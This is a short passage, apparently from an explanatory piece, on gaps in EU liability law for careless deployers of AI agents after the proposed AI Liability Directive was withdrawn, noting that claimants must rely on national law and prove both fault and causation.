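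The directive also covers only manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it doesn't reach a landlord who used a sound agent carelessly. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness led to what its AI system did, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. For now, anyone in Europe suing a careless deployer has to use national law, and usually has to prove both that the deployer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.
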